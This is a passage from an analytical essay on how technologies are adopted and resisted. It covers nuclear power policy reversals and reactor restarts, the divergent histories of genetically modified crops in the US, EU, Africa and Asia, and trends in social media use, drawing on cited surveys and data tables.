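Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot would eventually have ended nuclear power, and parliament set 2010 as the final year. But the two options that together won most of the votes let the industry finish the reactors it was building. The number of reactors doubled from 6 at the start of 1979 to 12 at the end of 1988, when they supplied 47% of Sweden's electricity. Sweden closed two under the policy, in 1999 and 2005. In 2010 parliament repealed the phase-out and allowed owners to replace old reactors. No owner did, and by the end of 2020 owners had closed four more because the reactors were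 losing money.

Italy acted faster. Voters rejected government support for nuclear power in November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, and the last reactors closed in 1990. A later government passed laws to bring nuclear power back, but in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, about 94% of those voting chose to repeal them. No Italian reactor was operating or under construction at the time, so the second vote changed what the law permitted but not the level of adoption.

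Germany changed course three times in about a decade. A 2002 law limited the life of existing reactors. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended those lives by an average of 12 years, then reversed itself within months of Fukushima. Eight of the country's 17 reactors closed in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. By then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut off much of Germany's gas, and approval of nuclear power had recovered. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59% of Germans said the final closure was wrong, but the law still required it.

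In Taiwan, where nuclear power supplied 41% of electricity in 1988, the Democratic Progressive Party won the 2016 election promising a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025. Reactors were to close as their 40-year licences expired. Voters removed the phase-out from the electricity law in a November 2018 referendum, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). Two months later, the economics minister still ruled out extensions and restarts. The last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, closed in May 2025, days after the opposition-controlled legislature had voted to let reactors run for 60 years.

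### Policies that came back

Taiwan voted again on 28 November 2026. About 62% of valid votes, 7.4 million, backed ending the nuclear-free policy. The measure also needed support from a quarter of eligible voters and received 37%. An August 2025 vote on reopening Maanshan had won a large majority but fell short of that threshold.

The new result does not reopen any plant. According to ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), the cabinet says nuclear power can return only if safety is assured, the waste problem is solved and society agrees. The state power company applied in March 2026 to restart Maanshan, which could take about two years. It is also unclear how well the vote measures public approval. The opposition Kuomintang put the question to voters on the same day as local elections and barely campaigned on it. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist, thought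 the party's own voters had driven the result.

Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025, but three Belgian reactors still closed that year, two of them after the repeal (RenewEconomy, *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*). In June 2026, Italy's Chamber of Deputies passed an enabling law for new reactors, and Estonia, which has never had a reactor, passed its first nuclear law. Couture and van de Wiel's *The Nuclear Renaissance* (2026) lists these votes among the signs of a revival but notes that earlier waves of enthusiasm came to little.

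The table compares the number of reactors running in 1988, near the peak of nuclear power's share, with the number in late 2026.

| | Reactors, end of 1988 | Reactors running, late 2026 | Latest change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 12 | 6 | Phase-out repealed in 2010 |
| Italy | 2 | 0 | Chamber passed enabling law in 2026 |
| Germany (West and East) | 28 | 0 | Closures confirmed in 2011 |
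| Taiwan | 6 | 0 | Voters rejected phase-out in 2026 |
| Belgium | 7 | 2 | Phase-out repealed in 2025 |

Four of the five have since loosened their policy, but none has more reactors running as a result. A government can close a reactor in a day, while opening one requires an owner, a site, money and about a decade. Changing the law also doesn't restore a plant that its owner has dismantled.

### Restarting reactors that already exist

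Reopening a closed plant should be much quicker than building one, and Japan has tried it on the largest scale. Before the Fukushima accident, its 54 reactors supplied over a quarter of its electricity. By May 2012, all of them had stopped. The government then planned to give up nuclear power by the end of the 2030s. The next government dropped that plan in 2014, and the first reactor restarted under new safety rules in August 2015.

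Eleven years later, Green counts 18 Japanese reactors still in long-term outage. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, had counted 19 early in 2026. The delays arise because several bodies can each keep a reactor from running. The national regulator has to approve expensive upgrades against earthquakes and tsunamis. Operators also seek the local governor's consent, although the law does not require it, and courts can order a shutdown even after a restart. In March 2016 a district court ordered two reactors at the Takahama plant to stop, weeks after one of them had restarted, and they stayed shut for more than a year. Japan's national policy has favoured nuclear power for longer than it opposed it, but output remains far below its 2010 level.

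Three closed nuclear plants in the United States are reopening, partly because technology companies want round-the-clock power for data centres. They closed because they could not compete with cheap gas and wind power or because their power contracts had ended, not because of a ban.

| Plant | Closed | Planned restart | Main buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 2022 | First planned for late 2025, then delayed | Rural electricity cooperatives |
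| Crane, Pennsylvania | 2019 | Late 2027 | Microsoft |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 2020 | 2029 | Google |

Crane is the new name of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, next to the one that melted down. Couture and van de Wiel report that Microsoft has agreed to buy its power for 20 years. Palisades has depended on a federal loan of about $1.5 billion. The three plants together have about 2.2 gigawatts of capacity, roughly 2% of the American nuclear total. The country has restarted an idle reactor at least once before, in 2007, when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, brought one back at Browns Ferry after 22 years.

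The technology companies' larger plans concern plants that do not exist yet. Amazon aims for 5 gigawatts by 2039 from small modular reactors, which would be built largely in factories. Meta's agreements cover up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, some of it from existing plants. None of the companies has disclosed the price it will pay, so the agreements do not yet show that new reactors can compete on cost. Contracts with existing plants add to supply only if the money expands a plant or keeps open one that would otherwise have closed.

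### What is under construction

Since 2023, 38 countries have endorsed a pledge to triple nuclear capacity by 2050. World Nuclear News reports that capacity would reach 1,457 gigawatts if countries met all their national targets, compared with 423 now. The critics count 375 gigawatts as of mid-2026, partly because they leave out reactors in long-term outage.

About 82 gigawatts are under construction, and utilities and governments have planned or proposed another 416. Some 550 gigawatts of the 2050 total are not tied to any specific project. Construction began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia, and seven reactors closed permanently that year. Tripling capacity would eventually require building about six times as fast as today, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026).

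China is the main exception to the stall. A state that wants reactors can still build them in series, as France did in the 1980s. In world totals, China's growth has hidden a decline in the rest of the world.

Approval has recovered in several countries without much effect on construction. Gallup found that 62% of Americans favoured nuclear power in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. Over the same period, the number of American reactors fell from 104 to 94, as owners closed 13 and opened three. In 1980 the IAEA expected the world to have between 1,030 and 1,650 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, and today's national targets for 2050 add up to a total within that range.

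## Genetically modified crops

American farmers took up genetically modified crops about as fast as Iowa farmers had taken up hybrid corn. Farmers in most European Union countries have never planted genetically modified crops, although companies had the same seeds to sell there and regulators had much the same evidence about safety.

A genetically modified crop carries genes that scientists inserted in a laboratory, often from an unrelated species. Two traits account for nearly all the land planted with these crops. Herbicide-tolerant plants survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Insect-resistant plants have a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and produce a protein that kills certain caterpillars and beetles.

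### Thirty years of American adoption

Seed companies introduced modified versions of the main American field crops in 1996. The table shows the share of each crop's land planted with modified seed. The 1996 figures for maize and cotton come from *Diffusion of Genetically Modified Crop Technology*, a working paper by de Grazia, Rada and Graff for the World Intellectual Property Organization, and the rest come from the US Department of Agriculture.

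| Year | Soybeans | Maize | Upland cotton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7% | 1% | 12% |
| 2000 | 54% | 25% | 61% |
| 2005 | 87% | 52% | 79% |
| 2010 | 93% | 86% | 93% |
| 2015 | 94% | 92% | 94% |
| 2020 | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| 2025 | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| 2026 | 95% | 92% | 94% |

Soybeans come closest to the smooth curve that stage models predict. Herbicide-tolerant varieties went from 17% of soybean land in 1997 to 68% in 2001, according to USDA ERS's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*. This is a logistic growth rate of about 0.6 a year, the same as for hybrid seed among the Iowa farmers Ryan and Gross studied. Adoption rose from 10% to 90% in ten years for soybeans, fourteen for cotton and fifteen for maize.

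Adoption was slower in maize because insect-resistant (Bt) seed costs more and pays for itself only where the insects are bad, and until 2003 the maize versions protected against only the European corn borer. This fits Griliches's explanation of adoption by profitability. Bt maize covered 19% of maize land in 2000 and 87% in 2025, after companies had added protection against rootworm and earworm. Intensity of use also kept growing, and by 2025 more than four-fifths of maize and cotton land had "stacked" seed, which combines insect resistance with herbicide tolerance.

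The genetically modified share of all three crops fell by one to three percentage points in 2026, based on USDA NASS's *Corn planted acreage down 3% from 2025* (2026) and the 2025 levels in Southeast AgNet (2025). Cotton's share has fallen that much in earlier years and recovered, so one year of decline does not by itself show a reversal.

Farmers adopted genetically modified crops because they were, on average, more profitable. De Grazia and his co-authors cite a meta-analysis by Klümper and Qaim (2014), which pooled 147 studies and found yields about a fifth higher, pesticide use 37% lower and farm profits more than two-thirds higher. The gains were larger for insect-resistant than for herbicide-tolerant crops, and larger in developing countries. Many of the underlying studies compare farmers who chose the seed with those who did not, so some of the difference may come from better farmers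 adopting first.

Outside the United States, some adoption curves were steeper and others were much less smooth. Modified soybeans went from 6% of Argentina's soybean land in 1997 to 90% in 2001, partly because Monsanto, the American company that developed them, had no patent there and farmers could save seed. Brazil's modified cotton reached 45% of the crop in 2007, fell to 18% by 2009, and then climbed to 94% in 2018. China's stayed between 66% and 69% from 2004 to 2010 before moving again. In Canada, the modified share of soybeans has never exceeded 82%. An S-curve fitted to the Brazilian figures in 2009 or the Chinese figures in 2010 would have been useless for forecasting.

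### Where the crops grow

Thirty countries grew a record 216 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2025, up 2.5% from the year before, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026).

The total is very concentrated. AgbioInvestor's *Global GM Crop Area Review* (2024) gives the figures for 2023:

| Country | Million hectares | Share of world total |
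|---|---|---|
| United States | 74.4 | 36% |
| Brazil | 66.9 | 32% |
| Argentina | 23.1 | 11% |
| India | 12.1 | 6% |
| Canada | 11.5 | 6% |
| All others | 18.3 | 9% |

Soybeans, maize, cotton and canola made up 99.2% of the area planted with genetically modified crops in 2024, according to *Global GMO acreage remains stagnant*, published by Inf'OGM, a French group critical of the technology. It also reports that modified crops occupy only 4.2% of the world's farmland, a total that appears to include pasture. They occupy roughly 13% of land under crops.

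China is the main source of new growth. The area planted with modified crops there rose 79% in 2025 as farmers began growing modified maize and soybeans on a commercial scale, after two decades in which the government had allowed little besides cotton. Ghana started growing a modified cowpea in the same year. Even so, the world adoption curve is mostly the sum of a few nearly complete national curves, and most countries have not adopted modified crops.

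Many countries that do not grow the crops still use them, and the EU is the clearest example. Of the authorisations governments issued between 1992 and 2024, 74% were for imports, mainly as food or animal feed, and 26% were for planting.

### How Europe stopped

The European Union at first authorised genetically modified crops. Under a 1990 directive, a company applied to one national regulator, which passed a favourable assessment to the others. If any government objected, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted a decision for governments to vote on, and ministers could change the draft only unanimously. In January 1997 the Commission authorised an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy this way, although France was almost alone in supporting it. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize within weeks, using a clause meant for new safety concerns. In April 1998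 the Commission authorised a second insect-resistant maize, Monsanto's MON810.

The EU approved no more genetically modified crops after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would hold up every new authorisation until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing modified food. Together they had enough votes to prevent a majority, and the Commission stopped forcing applications through without one. No law established this moratorium, which made it hard to challenge. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, and a WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

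By then the moratorium was over, at least formally. New laws in 2003 required labels on food whose ingredients contained more than 0.9% modified material, and in May 2004 the Commission authorised imports of a modified sweetcorn. The new approval procedure has at least as many points where an application can stop as the old one had.

| Step | Who acts | How an application can stop there |
|---|---|---|
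| Risk assessment | European Food Safety Authority | Requests for more data, which pause the deadline |
| Draft decision | European Commission | The Commission delays sending a draft to governments |
| Votes | National governments, in two committees | Neither side reaches a qualified majority (55% of countries with 65% of the population) |
| Final decision | European Commission | The Commission prefers not to act without governments' backing |
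| Planting | Each national government | An emergency ban or, since 2015, an opt-out |

EU governments almost never reach a qualified majority for or against authorisation, so the decision falls to the Commission, which has authorised many imports but hardly any planting. In 2001 the American company Pioneer applied to sell an insect-resistant maize called 1507, and the EU's scientific advisers repeatedly cleared it. When ministers voted in February 2014, 19 of 28 governments opposed it, too few under the voting weights to reject it. The Commission could then have authorised the maize but never did.

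The only new crop to get permission for planting was Amflora, a potato that the German company BASF had modified to make industrial starch. The Commission authorised it in March 2010. BASF gave up on it in January 2012 for lack of acceptance in Europe, and an EU court annulled the authorisation in 2013.

In 2015 the EU allowed governments to ban the planting of genetically modified crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wallonia, opted out that year. Some supporters had hoped that reluctant governments would stop blocking approvals for other countries once they could refuse planting at home. The EU has not approved a new genetically modified crop for planting since.

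MON810 maize is still the only modified crop that EU farmers grow, nearly all of it in Spain and a little in Portugal. Spain's area peaked at about 137,000 hectares in 2013 and had fallen to roughly a third of that a decade later, partly because drought cut the whole maize crop. European farmers also feed their animals tens of millions of tonnes of imported soya a year, most of it modified. The label rules do not cover meat, milk or eggs from those animals, so most shoppers who avoid modified food regularly eat these products without knowing that the animals were fed modified crops. Wagenvoort's sample of 120 technologies uses an American series for herbicide-tolerant maize, so this European history does not affect his curves.

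### The law on new genomic techniques

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 version of the directive also covered gene-edited plants. Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot and need not add anything from another species. After the ruling, these plants had to go through the same procedure as Monsanto's maize, which could take over ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026).

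The Commission proposed a separate, lighter law in 2023. Governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal in December 2025, and on 17 June 2026 Parliament approved *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (European Parliament, 2026) without amendments. That vote completed the law's passage, leaving only signature and publication (Council of the EU, 2026). The rules will apply from 2028, two years after the law enters into force.

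The Fresh Produce Consortium's *European Parliament Approves New Genomic Techniques* (2026) describes the two categories into which the law divides the plants. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once a regulator confirms that a plant qualifies, the law treats it much like any other. ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* reports that the remaining plants fall into category 2, where they stay under the rules for modified crops and governments can ban growing them. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

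Opponents call this deregulation. Inf'OGM (2026) argues that the vast majority of the announced new plants will escape the old controls, which is a fair description of category 1. But the law excludes from that category herbicide tolerance and the production of known insecticides, the two traits that dominate genetically modified crops worldwide. For the seeds that Americans have planted since 1996, the European procedure would be as hard in 2028 as it was in 2004.

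The change loosens the rules after almost three decades. A new method prompted it, and there is little sign that governments had changed their minds about the old one. Surveys offer limited help in judging whether public opinion had changed. In a 2010 Eurobarometer poll, 66% of Europeans said they were worried about genetically modified organisms in food, and in 2019 only 27% named them as a concern. The 2010 poll asked about each risk in turn, while the 2019 poll asked people to pick from a list, so much of the drop may come from the different question format.

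### Potatoes, cotton and rice

In Europe, governments stopped genetically modified crops near the start of their adoption. In other places, the crops had already spread or received all their permits before they were stopped.

Monsanto began selling its NewLeaf potatoes in North America in the mid-1990s. They resisted the Colorado potato beetle, and later versions also resisted viruses. By 1999 they covered about 4% of American potato land. Then the companies that buy potatoes for chips and crisps grew nervous. McCain said in late 1999 that it would stop taking modified potatoes, McDonald's told its suppliers that it did not want them, and the snack company Frito-Lay asked its growers not to plant them. Monsanto closed its potato business in 2001.

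No regulator had withdrawn a permit, and most customers did not know which potatoes they were eating. A handful of buyers decided NewLeaf's fate. It might have stayed a minor product anyway, because farmers could also use a new insecticide, introduced in 1995, that worked well on the beetle.

Farmers in Burkina Faso began planting Monsanto's insect-resistant cotton on a large scale in 2008. At the peak, nearly 150,000 households grew it, according to The Conversation's *How power shaped the success story of genetically modified cotton*. Studies reported higher yields and incomes, and supporters presented the country as a model for Africa.

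When ginned to separate fibre from seed, the modified cotton gave proportionally less fibre, and the fibres were shorter, which lowered the price of a crop that had earned a premium for its long fibres. The government and the cotton companies abandoned it in 2016. Down To Earth's *How power shaped the success story of genetically modified cotton* puts the losses at $76 million. DW reports an estimate of about $82 million for 2011 to 2016. It also reports Monsanto's reply that it owed no compensation because its seed had raised harvests and reduced pesticide use.

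Both sides may be right, since the farmers gained at harvest and the companies lost money when they sold the cotton. The companies' view prevailed because each of the three has the sole right to supply seed and buy cotton in its own zone, according to AgroPages' *Burkina Faso’s Bt cotton reversal*. The largest, which is mostly state-owned, handles over 80% of the crop. When the companies stopped supplying the modified seed, farmers had no other source. In 2018 the national cotton growers' union said it wanted the modified cotton back, according to *Why do academics in the Global North focus on Burkina Faso’s problems* (2021), published by Alliance for Science, which campaigns for the technology.

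**Golden Rice in the Philippines.** The European scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer developed Golden Rice to contain beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. They gave the technology away for use by poor farmers. The Philippine Rice Research Institute, which leads the project there, says in its *Malusog Rice Q&As* (2025) that about a cup may provide 30 to 50% of the vitamin A that a small child needs. A national survey in 2018 and 2019 found vitamin A deficiency in 15.5% of children under five.

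The Philippines declared Golden Rice safe to eat in December 2019 and allowed commercial growing in July 2021. The institute hoped it would make up 10% of the country's rice output within five to eight years. Seed growers planted 47 hectares of it in the 2023 dry season, according to Mongabay's *Is the genetically modified, nutrient-rich Golden Rice as safe as promised* (2023). The country plants close to 5 million hectares of rice a year.

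The farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others had already gone to court in October 2022. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit for Golden Rice, along with one for an insect-resistant aubergine. Pulta (2024) reports in *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* that the judges found no "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects and reasoned that the constitutional right to a healthy environment called for precaution. No new crop could meet a literal requirement of full certainty, but the court also told government agencies to strengthen their risk assessments and monitor crops after release, which they could do. It upheld its decision that August, which Greenpeace (2024) called a further win for farmers.

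The institute appealed to the Supreme Court in October 2024. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the case was undecided and the ban still in force. It also reports that Philippine farmers were growing modified maize on 741,000 hectares, up from about 11,000 two decades earlier. According to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), regulators allowed the planting of another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026. MASIPAG asked for its immediate suspension, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026).

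Technical problems, as well as campaigners, delayed Golden Rice. The first version, in 2000, contained too little beta carotene to be much use, and a later one yielded poorly in field trials, so breeders had to start again with another line. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argue that these problems mattered more than activism in the project's first fifteen years. The 2024 ruling is a different case, because by then farmers had seed and permission to grow it.

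### One aubergine in two countries

Aubergine farmers in South Asia spray heavily against a caterpillar that bores into the shoots and fruit. The Indian seed company Mahyco developed a variety with a Bt gene that kills the caterpillar. India and Bangladesh made opposite decisions about the same modification.

India's regulatory committee cleared a genetically modified aubergine in October 2009. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held public hearings in seven cities and in February 2010 imposed a moratorium that is still in place. Genetic Literacy Project's *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked* (2024) attributes the moratorium to serious health concerns that emerged in field trials. That does not fit the order of events, since the regulator cleared the crop after the trials. Ramesh said he imposed the moratorium because scientists disagreed,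 state governments were opposed, and there was no urgent need to introduce the crop without longer independent tests. Meanwhile, India adopted modified cotton as fast as almost any country, with its share of the cotton crop rising from 10% in 2005 to 90% in 2011.

Bangladesh authorised the genetically modified aubergine in October 2013, and 20 farmers planted it in early 2014. By 2018 about 27,000 farmers were growing it. A state research institute owned and multiplied the varieties and gave farmers seed that they could save, so they did not have to buy it from a foreign company each year. The agriculture minister was a determined supporter. In India, a private firm stood to profit, and state governments are responsible for farming. Several of them had announced that they would not allow the crop.

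The best single test of what the crop does for farmers also comes from Bangladesh. Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial with about 1,200 farmers in 200 villages. Farmers in half of the villages grew the modified aubergine, and the rest grew the same variety without the Bt gene. Yields were 51% higher with the gene, spending on pesticides was more than a third lower, and net revenue more than doubled. Random assignment means the results can't be explained by better farmers choosing the better seed, but the trial covered a single season, and its farmers received training and support that others might not get.

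India's moratorium probably cost its aubergine farmers a good deal. The trial had not been run when Jairam Ramesh, then environment minister, imposed the moratorium in 2010, but no Indian government has lifted it since the results came out.

### Why people objected

The evidence on safety cannot explain why America and Europe diverged, because both had the same evidence. The US National Academies reviewed some 900 studies in 2016 and found no sign that eating modified crops was riskier than eating conventional ones, and EU-funded research had reached much the same conclusion in 2010. The American public gave this evidence more weight than the European public did, but less than adoption figures suggest. In 2014 Pew Research Center found that 88% of American scientists, but only 37% of American adults, thought modified food safe to eat. The share of adults who said it was worse for health than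 other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018, even though such crops had covered about nine-tenths of the country's maize and soybean land for years.

One reason may be that many objections are not about risk. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed a sample of Americans that matched the population on age, gender and income, and found that 64% opposed genetic modification of food. Of those opponents, 71% agreed it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits, so another safety study would make little difference to them. They also felt more disgust than other respondents at the thought of eating genetically modified food.

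Survey respondents can say they would refuse a product at any price without having to act on it. Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2004) had shoppers in Grenoble bid real money for food, then told them which products contained genetically modified ingredients. About 35% would not buy those products at any price, 42% would if they were cheap enough, and 23% did not care. The sample was small and from one French city, but it suggests that well over half of shoppers in a country hostile to modified food could have become customers.

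Another explanation is that farmers got the benefits and shoppers got none. Modified soybeans and maize look and taste like any others, and savings on a crop used as chicken feed barely change the price of chicken. British supermarkets unintentionally tested whether shoppers would buy a modified food that did benefit them. From 1996 Sainsbury's and Safeway sold a clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes, which was cheaper by weight than ordinary purée, and customers bought about 1.8 million cans. Sales collapsed only after August 1998, when the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments. The Royal Society reviewed the work in 1999 and judged it flawed.

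This explanation does not easily account for Golden Rice. The rice benefits the people who eat it and offers farmers nothing extra, yet a Philippine court stopped it while modified maize for animal feed spread across the country. A benefit to consumers seems to help a crop sell, but it does not protect the crop from people who never wanted it on the market. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a Philippine study that links consumers' acceptance of the rice to how well officials communicate and how easily people think they could buy it.

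Buyers' power explains more of the individual cases. A retailer loses almost nothing by dropping modified ingredients but risks a campaign outside its shops if it keeps using them. In 1999 most large British supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own brands within months of each other. Exporters face the same pressure indirectly. In 2004 Monsanto shelved an effective herbicide-tolerant wheat after the Canadian Wheat Board warned that most of its foreign customers would refuse it. Herbicide-tolerant sugar beet had regulatory clearance in the United States by the late 1990s, but sugar companies did not want it because of their customers in the food industry. They accepted it in time for the 2008 planting, and by 2010 it made up about 95% of the American crop.

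Foreign buyers' refusal of modified crops can influence policy even in countries with no campaigns against those crops. Zambia rejected American maize during a food shortage in 2002, partly because officials feared that modified grain would get into farmers' fields and hurt exports to Europe.

Many accounts also blame bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, for European opposition to modified crops. BSE may well have weakened trust all over Europe, but it does not explain who objected first. In March 1996, after years of official reassurance, the British government admitted that the disease had probably infected people, and the first American shipments of modified soybeans reached European ports that autumn. Austria banned modified maize in early 1997, and more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against the technology that April, over four years before the country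 found its first case of BSE. British shoppers, who had most reason to distrust official advice, went on buying the tomato purée for two years.

### The critics' best argument

Critics' strongest argument against genetically modified crops concerns their effects on the farms that adopted them, and their weakest is that the food is poisonous. Herbicide-tolerant crops led millions of farmers to spray the same chemical year after year, and weeds that survived it multiplied. Perry, Ciliberto and colleagues (2016) used data on thousands of American farms from 1998 to 2011 to compare what the same farmers sprayed with and without the modified seed. They found that insect-resistant maize reduced insecticide use by about 11%, while herbicide-tolerant soybeans increased herbicide use by 28%, a difference that grew over time as resistant weeds spread. Glyphosate is less toxic than many of the weedkillers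 it replaced, so a greater weight of herbicide does not necessarily cause more harm, but early adopters' savings did not last.

Seed companies responded with crops that also tolerate dicamba, an older weedkiller that evaporates and drifts. In 2017 drift damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of American soybeans that could not tolerate it. Some farmers then bought the tolerant seed to protect their crops from neighbours' spraying. An adoption curve does not distinguish these farmers from enthusiasts. American courts struck down the permits for spraying dicamba on these crops in 2020 and again in 2024.

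An Iowa farmer could try an acre of hybrid corn at his own risk, but a farmer next to a dicamba field bears risk from a neighbour's decision. Critics such as MASIPAG also object on grounds of ownership. They fear that corporate seed will replace varieties that farmers have kept for generations and leave smallholders in debt.

These arguments are serious, but they apply mainly to the crops that spread most widely and much less to the ones that governments and courts stopped. Golden Rice is not herbicide-tolerant and carries no royalty for poor farmers, and the aubergine reduces spraying. Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* argues that countries differ mainly in how they define acceptable risk. That is true but incomplete, because the Philippines and India each allowed one modified crop, used for animal feed or textiles, to spread on a huge scale and blocked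 another that was meant for people to eat.

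## Social media

The backlash against social media came after most adults had become users, by which point stage models predict that a technology will have won acceptance. In Europe, by contrast, opponents stopped genetically modified crops before most farmers had tried them.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) defines a social media platform as an online service that mainly carries content from its users, distributes it by algorithm, lets users interact and earns money from advertisers. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) fit the definition, and YouTube partly does. A forecaster can track adoption of the whole category or of a single platform, and the two have behaved very differently.

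### One category, many platforms

According to Pew Research Center, 5% of American adults used at least one social media platform in 2005, and half did by 2011. A logistic curve through those two figures with a ceiling of 100% reaches 88% in 2015 and 99% in 2021. The actual share was about 65% in 2015 and about 72% in both 2019 and 2021.

The age groups reached their plateaus at different times:

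| US adults using any platform | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2005 | 7% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| May 2008 | 60% | 21% | 7% | 2% |
| May 2011 | 79% | 61% | 38% | 14% |
| August 2012 | 88% | 68% | 48% | 22% |
| July 2015 | 90% | 77% | 51% | 35% |
| February 2021 | 84% | 81% | 73% | 45% |

Young adults were close to their ceiling by 2012, and all the later growth came from people over 30. The overall ceiling also depends on what people count as social media. In 2021, 81% of adults told Pew they used YouTube but only 72% said they used social media, so at least 9% of adults used YouTube without counting it as social media.

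DataReportal's *Digital 2026* counts about 5.7 billion "user identities" worldwide, up from 2.27 billion in October 2015. One person can have several identities, so the number of people is lower.

Individual platforms have been much less stable. MySpace started in 2003 and peaked in 2008 with 75.9 million unique monthly visits in the United States, according to *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics* (Cannarella and Spechler, 2014). By 2011 it was obscure, and News Corp, which had bought it for $580 million in 2005, sold it for $35 million. Between 2008 and 2011, the share of American adults on at least one platform rose from about 21% to half. Most people who left MySpace had a better platform to move to, much like the farmers who replaced one hybrid with the next.

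Pew Research Center has since followed the main platforms among adults:

| US adults who use | 2012 | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 54% | 68% | 69% | 70% |
| Instagram | 9% | 28% | 40% | 51% |
| TikTok | – | – | 21% | 37% |
| Snapchat | – | – | 25% | 26% |
| X (Twitter) | 13% | 21% | 23% | 18% |

Pew Research Center surveyed people only by phone before 2023 (*Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, 2025), so small differences between earlier and later results mean little.

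Facebook use has been flat among adults for a decade but has fallen sharply among teenagers. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 71% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used Facebook in 2014–15 and 31% in 2025. Use of X fell from 33% to 16%. Teenagers still use other platforms heavily. About nine in ten use YouTube, six in ten or more use TikTok and Instagram, and 55% use Snapchat, and these shares have barely changed in recent years.

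Facebook use among teenagers was already about this low in 2022, and the oldest of those teenagers are now in their early twenties. Yet 69% of adults under 30 use Facebook, so some people probably join after leaving school. Assuming that teenagers would keep their habits as they aged would have led to a forecast of a decline among adults that has not happened.

### Has time spent peaked?

People may have started to spend less time on social media. *Has social media finally peaked?* (2025), a *Financial Times* article reprinted in the Irish Times, reports that time on social media peaked in 2022. The research company GWI analysed the online habits of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries for the article. By the end of 2024, people aged 16 and over in developed countries spent two hours and 20 minutes a day on social media, almost 10% less than at the peak. Teenagers and people in their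 twenties, who had been the heaviest users, cut back most. According to FlowingData's *Passed peak social media, maybe* (2025), 16- to 24-year-olds still spent more than two and a half hours a day.

Unlike in other regions, social media use in North America was still rising in 2024, when it was 15% higher than in Europe. Time spent on social media fell faster in the Asia-Pacific region than in Europe, according to *Has Social Media Usage Really Peaked?*, a post by the media agency the7stars.

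In a survey, S&P Global (2025) found that US adults overall spent less time on social media in 2025 than in 2023, but Gen Z adults, the youngest, spent more. These findings contradict GWI's for both the region and young people.

| Survey | People | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWI | 16 and over, developed countries | About 2.6 hours a day (2022) | 2.3 (end of 2024) |
| S&P Global | US adults | 2.7 (early 2023) | 2.4 (third quarter of 2025) |
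| S&P Global | US Gen Z adults | 4.5 (early 2023) | 5.1 (third quarter of 2025) |

Definitions explain some of the disagreement. A figure that includes video platforms will be higher. AAP's *Digital 2026*, a press release, puts women aged 16 to 24 at three hours and 40 minutes a day on social and video platforms combined. In the Youth Endowment Fund's *Violence and social media* (2026), a survey of nearly 10,000 children in England and Wales, teenagers reported more, with averages of 3.8 hours a day for 13-year-olds and 4.8 for 17-year-olds.

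All of these figures are self-reported, and people are poor judges of their own screen time. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that compared self-reports with device logs and found only a moderate correlation of about 0.4. This error would not hide a trend if it were constant, but it may change as people become embarrassed about their use. A fall of 10% in two years is also too small and too recent to distinguish from a saddle. For now, the evidence for a peak is reasonable in Europe and Asia and weak in the United States.

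People's reasons for using social media have changed more clearly. The Irish Times reports GWI data in which the proportions who use it to keep up with friends, express themselves or make new contacts have each fallen by more than 25% since 2014. More people say they open the apps to fill spare time.

### The forecast that Facebook would collapse

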